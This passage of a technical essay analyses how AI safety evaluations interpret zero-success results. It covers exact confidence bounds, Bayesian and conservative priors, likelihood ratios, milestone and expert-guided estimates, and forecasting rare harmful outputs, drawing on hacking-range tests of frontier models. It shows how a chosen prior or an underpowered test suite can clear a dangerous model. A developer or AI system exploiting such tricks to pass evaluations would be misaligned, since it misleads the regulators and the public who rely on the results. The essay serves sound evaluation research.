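The cause of the failures matters too. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI's later comparison of open and closed models could not determine whether models failed because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep to a plan over a long attack. If planning was the obstacle, a human who supplied the plan might have helped a model get past it, even though the model's measured success rate was zero.

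"The Last Ones" is now close to useless for ruling out a capability in leading models, because GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole attack on average in a later comparison. NIST puts the average for the most capable US models at 28.5 of the 32 steps. AISI is building new simulations with active defenders.

### Two audits of published claims

Two studies from 2026 examined whether published evaluations support the claims attached to them. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their one-sided test to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered, meaning the evaluations were too small for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

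Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 challenges, which would be too few to support a policy claim that implies a threshold of 5%. If the challenges are independent, a model with a success rate of exactly 5% fails all 13 of them 51% of the time. Even 13 failures, the strongest evidence this suite can provide for the claim, would therefore give a p-value of 51%. Google DeepMind could have calculated this before running any attempts. At a threshold of 25%, the same 13 failures would give a p-value of 2.4% and support the claim.

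The finding therefore depends on the threshold each policy claim implies. Companies seldom state this threshold as a rate, and a developer could always reply that it meant a higher one than its critics assumed. But it would then have to defend the higher threshold in public.

Kaur audited eight public suites, most of them collections of prompts that try to get harmful text out of a model. These are much larger than the hacking suites, and seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1%. They are too small to rule out rarer harms. For example, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 73% chance of producing no harmful output on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts.

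A test suite can be large enough to show that a model's harm rate is below 1% but far too small to show that the model is safer than its predecessor. Kaur simulated using the same suites to test whether a new model had halved a 1% harm rate, the size of improvement that safety reports most often claim. The suites detected a real halving between 15% and 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

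Kaur acknowledges that this audit assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them, treats prompts as independent, and puts suites that measure different things on one scale. XSTest, for instance, uses 250 safe prompts to measure whether a model refuses too much, so a low score has no bearing on dangerous output.

The effort of building each test probably explains much of the difference in size between the two kinds of suite. A prompt is a sentence or two, while a practice network takes skilled people days or weeks to build. As a result, the tests that most closely resemble a severe attack tend to have the fewest trials.

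Kaur also reviewed nine documents, published between 2023 and May 2025, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta described their models. Only one result included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how correlated the trials were. Kaur calls this review preliminary.

The Gemini 3 Pro report does better on hacking, where it gives exact counts, but it doesn't give them for every test. Outside testers ran about 75,000 prompts to see whether the model would engage with extremism and threats to democracy, and Google DeepMind reports only that the rate of overtly harmful responses was "low". With that many independent prompts, even ten harmful responses would give an upper bound of 0.02% on that rate. This was the largest test in the report and could have supported its strongest numerical claim, but the report leaves out the number of harmful responses,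 which the testers must have had.

### Kaur's reporting template

To fix this, Kaur proposes a 22-entry form that a developer would fill in for each type of harm before citing a clean result. Kaur designed it for tests of harmful output, but most of it carries over to capability tests. The table applies the main entries to Gemini 3 Pro's 13 new challenges.

| Entry | Gemini 3 Pro, new hacking challenges |
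|---|---|
| Trial unit | One challenge, solved if any attempt succeeds |
| Trials and successes | 13 and 0 |
| Attempts per trial | 75 for this model, with no separate figure for the new set |
| Correlation between trials | Not reported |
| Upper bound on the raw counts | Not reported; 20.6% by the exact method |
| Upper bound allowing for correlation | Not reported; up to 34.8% if challenges of one attack type go together |
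| Standard of evidence, fixed in advance | Not reported as a number |
| Detection rate on a positive control | Not reported |
| Strongest claim supported | The model solves fewer than about 21% of such challenges, if they are independent |

Kaur argues that developers can mostly fill in the form by publishing numbers they already have. They clearly have the counts, the unit and the raw bound, and publishing those alone would let readers do the rest of the arithmetic.

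Other entries, such as the test's detection rates on dangerous and safe models, require new work. The rate for safe models is harder to measure because nobody can be sure which models are safe. The correlation can't be estimated from a run of failures, so the form accepts an upper limit instead. The most cautious limit amounts to counting each group of related tasks as one trial.

The form asks for an effective sample size, which could mislead a hurried reader into putting that number into the Clopper-Pearson formula, something Kaur says not to do. A shorter form that more developers completed would probably be more useful than the full 22 entries.

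### What official guidance asks for

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice agree to run evaluations that are scientifically rigorous, valid outside the test environment and reproducible. The code does not set a confidence level or a minimum number of trials. A signatory could therefore report 0 successes in 13 trials or 0 in 300 for the same risk, and would have to make its own case that the number of trials was enough.

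NIST addressed statistics more directly in February 2026 with AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI evaluation. According to a summary by the lab Future Ethics, NIST wants evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model, disclose its assumptions and sometimes report results under more than one model. It also distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its accuracy on the wider class of questions the benchmark represents.

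Gemini 3 Pro solved 0 of the benchmark's 13 challenges. Its success rate on the wider set of similar challenges, which is what matters for safety, could be as high as 20.6%, or 34.8% under a different assumption about which challenges are related. Reporting both bounds with their assumptions would be a straightforward way to follow NIST's advice, which does not specify how low the success rate on a dangerous task has to be.

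AISI has released a tool, optstop, which it describes as continuing to test where results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise or stable enough. This saves computing on ordinary benchmarks. But stability is a poor reason to stop when the goal is to rule out a capability, because results already look perfectly stable after five failures in a row. The developer would need to add a stopping rule, such as Wald's, that limits the chance of wrongly ruling out the capability.

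### The developers' reply

Developers can fairly answer that they never claimed a numerical bound. Google DeepMind's critical levels describe harm in the world, and Shah and colleagues explain that such levels are hard to test because they are fairly abstract and evaluators can only use stand-ins. Nobody can run a trial in which an amateur builds a bioweapon with a model's help, so evaluators may instead ask whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. A precise upper bound on the score of a stand-in could give a false impression of rigour.

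Developers also don't rely on one suite. To assess Gemini 3 Pro's hacking ability, Google DeepMind used two sets of its own challenges, outside testers and a review by security experts. Combining evidence can make it much less likely that a dangerous model is missed. If three independent tests each had a 30% chance of missing such a model, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But this benefit depends on the tests being independent and their results agreeing. If all three gave the model the same inadequate tools, they could all miss the same ability. The evidence for Gemini 3 Pro was also mixed, since the older challenges triggered the alert and only the newer ones clearly indicated that the model was below the critical level.

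Google DeepMind says that its safety margins allow for uncertainty in its threat models and tests, and that it treats a model as dangerous if it cannot rule out the critical level. It did this with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reporting that it could not at first rule out the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It later concluded that the model was below that level. With Gemini 3 Pro, it kept safeguards for both these weapons and hacking even though it had found the model to be below both critical levels, which reduces the damage if either finding is wrong.

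The protection a margin gives depends on its size, which Google DeepMind does not state, and on whether the threshold stays fixed. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for those weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did better on a test of planning DNA cloning experiments, but the company found it below the alert threshold under a revised framework, which it considers better matched to real harm. The revision may well be an improvement, but a reader can't tell how much of the change in verdict comes from the model and how much from the new rules.

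*AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues more broadly that developers usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. That criticism applies to expert judgement as much as to statistics. An expert panel may have good reasons for clearing a model that solves 11 of 12 hard challenges, but outsiders can't assess those reasons without seeing them.

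Relying on judgement is easiest to justify when a model is far from dangerous. AISI finds safety cases based on inability convincing for weak systems, but less so as test results approach the level that would call for stronger safeguards. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one of the 12 hard challenges, so a rough argument was probably good enough. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold, so its developer needed a stronger argument.

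Small suites can also be adequate for modest claims. Fourteen independent trials without a success are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a model's success rate is below 20%, and for some threats that may be all a developer needs to show. Google DeepMind's new set had 13 challenges, one too few for that claim. Showing a rate below 5% would have required 59.

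## How prior evidence changes the meaning of a zero result

Few developers can build 59 suitable challenges, but most have some evidence about a model before they test it, such as results from its predecessors and from easier tests. The exact upper bound does not take this evidence into account, so it is 9.5% after 30 failures whether the model is a small chatbot or the most capable system yet trained. In Bayesian statistics, the evaluator first states how probable each success rate seems given this evidence, then uses the test result to revise those probabilities.

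### Priors and beta distributions

The prior is the probability the evaluator gives each possible success rate before the test, and the posterior is the revised probability afterward. To get the posterior, the evaluator multiplies each rate's prior by the probability of the test result at that rate, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. Suppose the only possible rates are 1% and 10%, and they seem equally likely before the test. Thirty failures in 30 trials have a probability of 74% at the lower rate and 4.2% at the higher one, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 5%.

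In reality p can be anything from 0 to 1, so the prior is a curve. The usual choice is again a beta distribution, whose height at p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

A run of n failures multiplies the prior curve by (1 − p)^n, which gives another beta distribution with b + n in place of b. Each success would add 1 to a. The prior therefore works like a record of earlier trials with a successes and b failures.

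### Laplace's rule of succession

If a and b are both 1, the curve is flat and all success rates are equally likely. After n failures, the probability that p exceeds some value x is (1 − x)^(n + 1). Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

If all success rates are considered equally likely beforehand, the upper limit after 30 failures is 9.2%. This is close to the exact bound of 9.5% because its formula is the same as the exact one but counts one extra failure. The same assumption gives a 20% probability that the model's success rate is above the developer's 5% threshold, close to the p-value of 21%. People who misread the p-value as this probability are therefore nearly right here, provided that they started from the same assumption.

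If the prior on the success rate p is uniform and all n trials have failed, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. To derive it, we can treat each trial as a uniform random number between 0 and 1 that counts as a success if it falls below p. Under the uniform prior, p is a random number of the same kind, so after n failures it is the lowest of n + 1 numbers. The next number is equally likely to land in any of the n + 2 gaps around them, and only one gap lies below p.

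With a uniform prior on the success rate, a model that has failed all 30 trials has a 1 in 32 (3.1%) chance of succeeding on the next one. After n straight failures, the chance that the next m trials all fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the model has only a 51% chance of failing all of the next 30.

Laplace applied his rule to five thousand years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands why it rises. The rule is for people who know only that both outcomes are possible, and a developer usually knows more than that about its model.

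### Neutral priors that disagree

Statisticians have proposed several priors for people who don't want to favour any particular rate. A popular one, named after Harold Jeffreys, sets a and b to one half. Jeffreys wanted conclusions that did not depend on whether we express a chance as a probability or in another form, such as odds. The resulting curve has peaks at 0% and 100%. A run of failures removes the peak at 100% and leaves the one at 0%, so the upper limit is only about 1.9/n.

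| Prior | Prior probability that p is below 5% | 95% upper limit after 30 failures | Failures needed for a 5% limit | Chance that a model with a true rate of 5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 9.2% | 58 | 5.1% |
| Jeffreys | 14% | 6.2% | 38 | 14.2% |

A developer could skip 20 networks by choosing a different "neutral" prior. Winkler and colleagues show that making a and b even smaller brings the limit as close to zero as the developer likes. They conclude that an analysis of zero successes can't be called objective when reasonable schools of thought disagree this much.

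The uniform prior is also odd, because it isn't neutral about repeated attempts. If all success rates for a single attempt are equally likely, there is a 93% prior probability that ten independent attempts have a better than even chance of at least one success. Tuyl and colleagues still favour the uniform prior, which is one of only two common neutral priors that agree with the rule of three. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on Bayesian evaluation of language models, uses it as a conservative and reproducible starting point. For a rule-out claim, the uniform prior is clearly better than the Jeffreys prior because it keeps the rate of false clearance close to 5%.

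### The case for informative priors

Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on real knowledge. A neutral prior puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which is absurd for most rare events. They return to the new contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. Doctors know that the old agent causes serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. Suppose doctors expect the same risk from the new agent on average, and are 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. A beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96 fits both judgements and carries about as much weight as 28 patients. After the 167 patients, the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

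Winkler and colleagues call this being "candid" rather than conservative. They varied the weight of the prior from 1 to 5,000 patients and found that the limit never exceeded 0.4%. But the low limit depends heavily on the shape of the beta curve. With those values of a and b, the doctors would be about 66% sure, before treating anyone, that the risk was below one in a million. That figure comes from the beta formula, since the doctors supplied only an average and a 95% limit.

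A developer that wants to release a model can exploit this freedom. If it sets a to 1 and b to 29, the model's 30 failures give an upper limit of 4.95% and the model passes. Raising b to 59 gives the same limit from the prior alone, so the model passes without any testing.

Drug companies have a similar incentive. In *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to specify and justify the prior in the trial protocol, and to explain how much it influences the result and how often the planned trial would lead to a wrong conclusion. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that the guidance also calls for explicit success criteria and reproducible computation. These rules would expose the developer's trick. A test that passes any model that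 fails 30 attempts in a row will clear 21% of models whose true success rate is 5%, whatever prior the developer used to justify it.

### Borrowing from the previous model

Suppose the developer's previous model failed on 300 networks of the same kind, and the new one has failed on 30. If both models had the same success rate, the developer could add the results together. With a uniform prior, 330 failures give an upper limit of 0.9% on that rate. The old model's failures alone would give 1.0%, so the new test would barely lower the limit.

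But developers train new models to be better than the old ones. Suppose the new model has either jumped to a success rate of 5% or is as incapable as its predecessor. The probability of thirty failures in a row is 21% if it jumped and about 91% if it didn't. After seeing thirty failures, the developer can be 95% sure that there was no jump only if the chance of a jump was below about 18% before the test. Testing the old model on 3,000 networks instead of 300 would raise that threshold only to about 20%, because the old model's failures are no evidence about what the new training achieved.

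Seven models released over eighteen months failed to complete an attack on AISI's simulated corporate network. If each model counts as one trial, the rule of succession gives the next model a 1 in 9 (11%) chance of succeeding. About two months after the last of those releases, AISI reported that an early Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack. The rule treats the models as interchangeable, but almost every generation had got further into the network than the last. An evaluator who took that trend into account would have put the chance of success well above 11%.

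Engineers who assess safety-critical software face the same question when a new program replaces an old one. For them the event to rule out is a software failure, which corresponds to a success in a capability test. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an assessor who knows the old program's failure rate, pA, and has confidence c that the new program is no worse. Before any testing, the new program's expected failure rate could be as high as

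1 − (1 − pA) × c

With a pA of 1% and 90% confidence, the worst case is 10.9%. Most of that comes from the 10% chance that the new program is worse, because nothing limits how much worse it might be. Replacement software is meant to fail less often, but a new AI model is meant to succeed more often. A developer with only 20% confidence that its new model is no more capable than the last would get a worst case of 80%.

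Being certain that the new program is no worse than the old one doesn't justify using the old program's record as the prior. Suppose the old program was equally likely to be perfect or to fail half the time. Thirty clean runs would practically rule out the bad case. But if the new program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail 5% of the time, thirty clean runs still leave an 18% probability of the bad case, because rarer failures are harder to detect.

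Some claims of "no worse" are easier to defend than others. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. The AI equivalent would be adding a filter to the same model. They would still allow for some doubt, based on how often such additions have made systems worse.

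### Conservative Bayesian inference

The doctors' prior went wrong because the formula used to complete it introduced beliefs they did not hold. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, avoids this by requiring only part of a prior. The assessor states what the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with that statement, and reports the result from the least favourable one.

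Suppose the developer can defend one statement, that there is an 80% chance that its model's success rate is at most 1%. It wants to know how sure it can be, after n failures, that the rate is below 5%. The least favourable prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 1%, where a run of failures is least likely among the permitted rates. It puts the other 20% at 5%, where a dangerous model is most likely to escape detection. If θ is the prior confidence, the posterior confidence is at least

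θ × 0.99^n / (θ × 0.99^n + (1 − θ) × 0.95^n)

| Prior confidence that p is at most 1% | Confidence that p is below 5% after 30 failures | Failures needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 106 |
| 50% | 78% | 72 |
| 80% | 93% | 38 |
| 90% | 97% | 19 |

With 80% prior confidence, the developer needs 38 failures, the same number as with the Jeffreys prior, but outsiders can debate the stated 80% confidence instead of the shape of a prior distribution.

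Prior evidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing required. RAND calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reduces this to 69 million with a partial prior. The formula above, adapted to miles, gives about the same figure for an assessor who is initially 90% sure that the cars are at least a hundred times safer than the limit. The reduction disappears if deaths occur. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

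A single success would damage the developer's claim even more. The claim allows the whole 80% to sit at a success rate of exactly zero, which one success rules out. Only the dangerous rates would remain, and the guaranteed confidence would drop to zero. To prevent this, the developer would also have to defend a minimum success rate, such as one in 10,000.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports how much assurance comes from the shape of an ordinary prior alone. With a uniform prior, 99% confidence that a program would handle its next 46 demands required 4,602 demands without a failure. When the analysis kept only a few of the uniform prior's probabilities and assumed the worst about the rest, the requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, because most of the assurance had come from the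 prior's shape between those few points.

The method still adds no evidence of its own. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the partial prior strongly influences the answer for extremely demanding targets. An AI developer would therefore have to justify its 80%, and the previous model's failures are a weak basis for it.

### Likelihood ratios and Kaur's ceiling

An evaluator can also report the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the reader. This ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is safe. The reader multiplies their prior odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio to get the odds after the test.

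Kaur compares a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%. For 520 prompts without a harmful output, the ratio is

(0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77

If a reader starts with a 50% probability that the model has the higher rate, a zero result lowers it to 44%. One harmful output gives a likelihood ratio of 1.54 and raises the probability from 50% to 61%, so neither result is strong evidence.

At these rates one harmful output is the stronger evidence, while at ten times these rates a clean result is stronger. Kaur calculates where the two are equal. If the safe rate is r times the dangerous one, this happens when the dangerous rate is about

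ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

For 520 prompts and an r of one half, the crossing point is 0.13%. Below that rate, even a dangerous model would usually produce no harmful outputs, so their absence is unsurprising. The crossing point falls as n grows, so in a larger test a clean result is stronger evidence than a single success over a wider range of rates. For the developer's 30 networks, with rates of 5% and 1%, the crossing point is about 3.4%. The 5% rate is above it, so 30 failures are stronger evidence than one success. The 30 failures favour the lower rate by a factor of 3.4, while one success in 30 favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5.

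Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which a single result could shift the odds, within a given budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring result is no harmful outputs, and rescoring the same results can't make it more reassuring. If the dangerous rate is below about 0.0014%, even zero harmful outputs from 100,000 prompts would cut the odds that a model has the dangerous rate, rather than half that rate, by less than half.

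The developer's 30 networks can also provide only limited evidence. Thirty failures are only 4.7 times as likely from a model that can never succeed as from one that succeeds 5% of the time. Starting from even odds between the two, that leaves an 18% probability that the model is at the 5% threshold.

A zero result can be stronger evidence of safety when the test separates safe from dangerous models more sharply. In Kaur's earlier example, one failed campaign gave a factor of nine. Matching that with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 failures in a row if the success rate were 0.1% for dangerous models and 0.05% for safe ones.

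Using a likelihood ratio to decide whether to release a model still requires a prior. Kaur gives 915 as the number of clean prompts needed to tell a 1% harm rate from 0.5% when a wrong release is a hundred times as bad as a delay. That number assumes the two rates are equally likely before the test. Someone who starts out 90% sure that the model has the lower rate needs only 478. The ratio also depends on the safe rate chosen for comparison. The developer's 30 failures favour 1% over 5% by a factor of 3.4, but favour 4% over 5% by only 1.4.

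### What a decision-maker can say

After 30 failures, the developer could make any of these statements to the people deciding on a release.

| Method | Statement after 0 successes in 30 trials |
|---|---|
| Exact bound | A model with a success rate of 9.5% or more would do this well at most 5% of the time |
| Uniform prior | If all rates seemed equally likely beforehand, there is a 20% probability that this model's rate is above 5% |
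| Partial prior | Anyone who was 80% sure that the rate was at most 1% can now be at least 93% sure that it is below 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | The result is 3.4 times as probable at a rate of 1% as at 5% |

Only the two statements that use a prior give a probability that this particular model is dangerous; the exact bound does not. A company needs that probability to weigh the harm from a release against the cost of a delay. If its managers treat "95% confidence" as a 95% probability, they are using a prior they didn't choose.

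A regulator that oversees many developers has a better reason to rely on the exact bound, because it can't easily check each developer's prior and the developers want their models to pass. The bound's limit on false clearance holds whatever anyone believed beforehand, as long as the trials are independent and the developer followed its plan.

The developer can serve both audiences by publishing its prior and the false clearance rate of its clearance rule before the test. A company that plans to clear its model after 38 failures, because it is already 80% sure that the success rate is at most 1%, would have to disclose that the same rule clears 14% of models with a true success rate of 5%. A regulator that finds the 80% prior convincing might accept this, and one that doesn't can ask for 21 more networks.

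## Estimating success rates too low to observe directly

Long tasks can make the necessary number of trials unaffordable. Suppose the developer moves on to larger practice networks, where one attempt takes the model two days and costs $2,000. The 299 attempts needed for a threshold of 1% would cost about $600,000, not including the cost of building the networks. Zero successes in a cheaper test would not distinguish a rate of one in ten billion from a rate ten billion times smaller, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out.

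Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate very low success rates from fewer runs than direct observation would need, partly to work out the risk over many attempts. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing runs.

### Multiplying milestones

Phuong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, divided long tasks into steps, called milestones, that the model has to complete in a fixed order. They started the model at each step with the earlier steps already done, and recorded how often it completed that step. Multiplying these rates together gives an estimate of the success rate for the whole task.

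A break-in might have three steps, and the developer could run the model 50 times from the start of each.

| Step | Successes in 50 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Get a foothold on one machine | 10 | 20% |
| Reach the file server | 5 | 10% |
| Take full control of the server | 5 | 10% |

The estimated success rate is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2%. If each step costs a third as much as a full attempt, the developer could have made 50 full attempts for the same money, but at a 0.2% success rate, there is a 90% chance that all of them would fail. The product also has a smaller standard error, 0.14 percentage points compared with 0.63 for 50 full attempts. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows that splitting a task into necessary steps never increases the standard error if each step gets as many runs as the whole task would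 have had.

The method assumes that the model can solve the task only by completing these steps in this order. It also assumes that the model does as well from a prepared start as from a position it reached by itself.

### How the product goes wrong

The second assumption fails if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the model can complete every step on the tenth of networks that run familiar software, and no steps on the others. If the developer tests each step on randomly chosen networks, all three rates will be about 10% and their product about 0.1%. The true rate of completing all three steps is 10%, a hundred times higher than that estimate.

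Multiplying the rates is valid even when the steps are related, as long as the developer measures each rate from positions that the model reached by itself. In this example, the model would reach the second step only on networks it knows, so the second and third rates would be 100% and the product would be correct. Højmark and colleagues did this by starting their runs from randomly chosen earlier runs that had completed the previous step. Phuong and colleagues started theirs from solutions written by people. Using human solutions is the only option once the model fails a step every time, which is also when a developer most needs the method.

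The first assumption fails if the model can take an unforeseen route. For example, it might find an administrator's password in a backup on the first machine and skip the other two steps. If that happens in 1% of attempts, the true rate is about 1.2%, six times the estimate.

These assumptions matter most when every run fails. Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones, and both failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, their Bayesian 97.5% upper limit on the chance of completing the task in one trial was less than one in 2,700. The calculation treats the success rates at the four milestones as independent, with a uniform prior for each.

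We can also calculate exact 97.5% confidence bounds from the same forty failures. If the chance of completing the whole task is P, and each step from its prepared start is at least as easy as the whole task, then all forty runs fail with probability at most (1 − P)^40. This gives an upper bound on P of 8.8%, however closely the steps are related. If the chance of passing each step also stays the same whatever happened earlier in the attempt, the bound is 8.8% to the fourth power, or about one in 16,600. We can't test this assumption of constant chances with the forty failures, and it lowers the bound by a factor of almost 1,500.

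### Letting an expert choose the next action

When a model could not pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues sometimes had an expert help it. At each step, the model proposed several actions, and software sorted them by the probability the model assigned them. The expert chose the first one that seemed likely to make progress. The researchers then measured how much help the model needed and converted this into an estimated success rate.

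If the expert picks the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimate by

1/(i(i + 1))

This factor is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third, and the factors for all positions add up to 1. If an expert picks the first action at step one of a three-step task, the third at step two and the second at step three, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or about 0.7%.

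The estimate assumes that these fixed factors match the model's own chance of making progress at each point. They often can't match it, because each factor is at most one half even when nearly every action the model proposes would work. The estimate for a task that needs twenty easy actions is therefore at most one in a million, although the model might complete the task every time.

Højmark and colleagues relate the method to importance sampling, a standard technique in which a researcher samples from a distribution that produces the rare event more often, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. The correct factor for an action is its probability when the model acts alone, divided by its probability when the expert chooses. An action's position in a sorted list doesn't determine that ratio.

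### A test on ten tasks

To test both methods, Højmark and colleagues needed tasks on which the model succeeds often enough to measure its success rate directly. They used ten tasks, which involved running code, working in a terminal and solving logic or mathematics problems. Several were adapted from the GAIA benchmark. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and the older GPT-3.5 attempted four. Each task had between two and eight milestones. They chose strongly sequential tasks, which favours the milestone method.

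The model made 100 full attempts at each task for the direct estimate and 100 runs at each step for the milestone estimate. The expert method used three guided runs per task, with 16 proposed actions at each point. In the direct rates below, an attempt counts as a success if the final answer was right.

| Task | Direct rate | Milestone estimate | Milestone upper limit (97.5%) | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
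| Agent script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 17.6% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| Debugging program | 40% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 31.7% | 39.8% | 1.7% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 13.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 0.2% |
| Food sales | 95% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 5.5% |
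| Double then double | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |

All ten milestone estimates were lower than the direct rate, typically by about a quarter. In seven cases the direct rate was above the estimate's upper limit. Two of those seven exceeded the limit by less than two percentage points, which is well within the sampling error of 100 attempts, but the other five gaps are too large to be explained by chance. The largest relative error was on the hardest task, where the model succeeded in 3 of 100 attempts and the estimate was 0.1%. If the true success rate were at the upper limit of 0.3%, three or more successes in 100 attempts would happen about 0.4% of the time.

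Højmark and colleagues also graded the full attempts more strictly, counting a success only if the model had submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. Under that rule, only one task's direct rate fell outside the limits. The multiplication therefore worked when the model had to follow the prescribed route. The shortfall came from attempts that reached the right answer some other way, and real intruders have no reason to follow the prescribed route.

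The expert estimates were lower than the direct rate on every task, by factors of about 4 to at least 500. In "Double then double", the model must double a number repeatedly, in eight steps. GPT-3.5 succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method estimated 0.4%, or about (1/2)^8. The estimates were this low even though Højmark and colleagues excluded failed guided runs, which would have counted as zero.

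Nine of the ten directly measured rates were 25% or higher, so the test barely covers the low rates for which these methods are needed. A task that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts may have more or fewer unforeseen routes to a solution than these tasks did. Checking this would take tens of thousands of attempts.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

An evaluator testing for harmful text can measure the probability that each prompt produces a harmful response, instead of recording only whether one response was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among far more prompts.

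They found that the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. If Q is the probability reached by the top one in n prompts, −log Q falls by the same proportion each time n is multiplied by ten. In this invented example, that proportion is one half.

| Prompts (n) | Probability reached by the top one in n |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
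| 100,000 | 1 in 3 if the pattern were steeper, 1 in 10 if it holds |

A test with 1,000 prompts would cover the first two rows, and a developer that sampled one response to each prompt would almost certainly see nothing harmful. But the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to produce a harmful response one time in ten.

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it, and extend the line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions but not all, so the method assumes that the line continues beyond the scores observed in the test. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones.

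In the main experiments by Jones and colleagues, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for two Claude models and their base models. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250.

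The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. That is still far too often for a 95% upper bound, which should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still needed. Their largest extrapolations covered a factor of 1,000, while a widely used model receives billions of requests a day.

Most of these experiments used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. When Jones and colleagues instead counted useful answers regardless of wording, they had to sample at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. Their forecasts of whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were then correct in 75% of cases.

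This wouldn't help the developer with its practice networks. The chance of a break-in depends on how the network responds, so the developer can't calculate it from the model's word probabilities. It would have to estimate the chance from repeated attempts, and if they all failed, it would have no nonzero success rates to fit a line to.

### Searching the possible responses

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and sampling one. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Nazeri and colleagues, whose sampling experiments produced the jumping Clopper-Pearson bounds, also use these probabilities to find harmful responses that sampling would almost never produce.

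Their algorithm treats the possible responses to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds one token.

1. Start with an empty response.
2. Pick the partial response that looks most promising, based on its probability and on how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity on known harmful responses.
3. Extend it with each of the most probable next tokens, for example the top ten.
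4. If an extended response is already harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it. Any continuation would count as harmful too.
5. Repeat until the computing budget runs out, using the second half of the budget to complete the most promising responses.

The running total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful response, because the algorithm counts each branch once and unexplored branches can only add to the total. A poor guess in step 2 wastes computing, but the total is still a valid lower bound. The bound has no confidence level because the algorithm adds up known probabilities instead of sampling.

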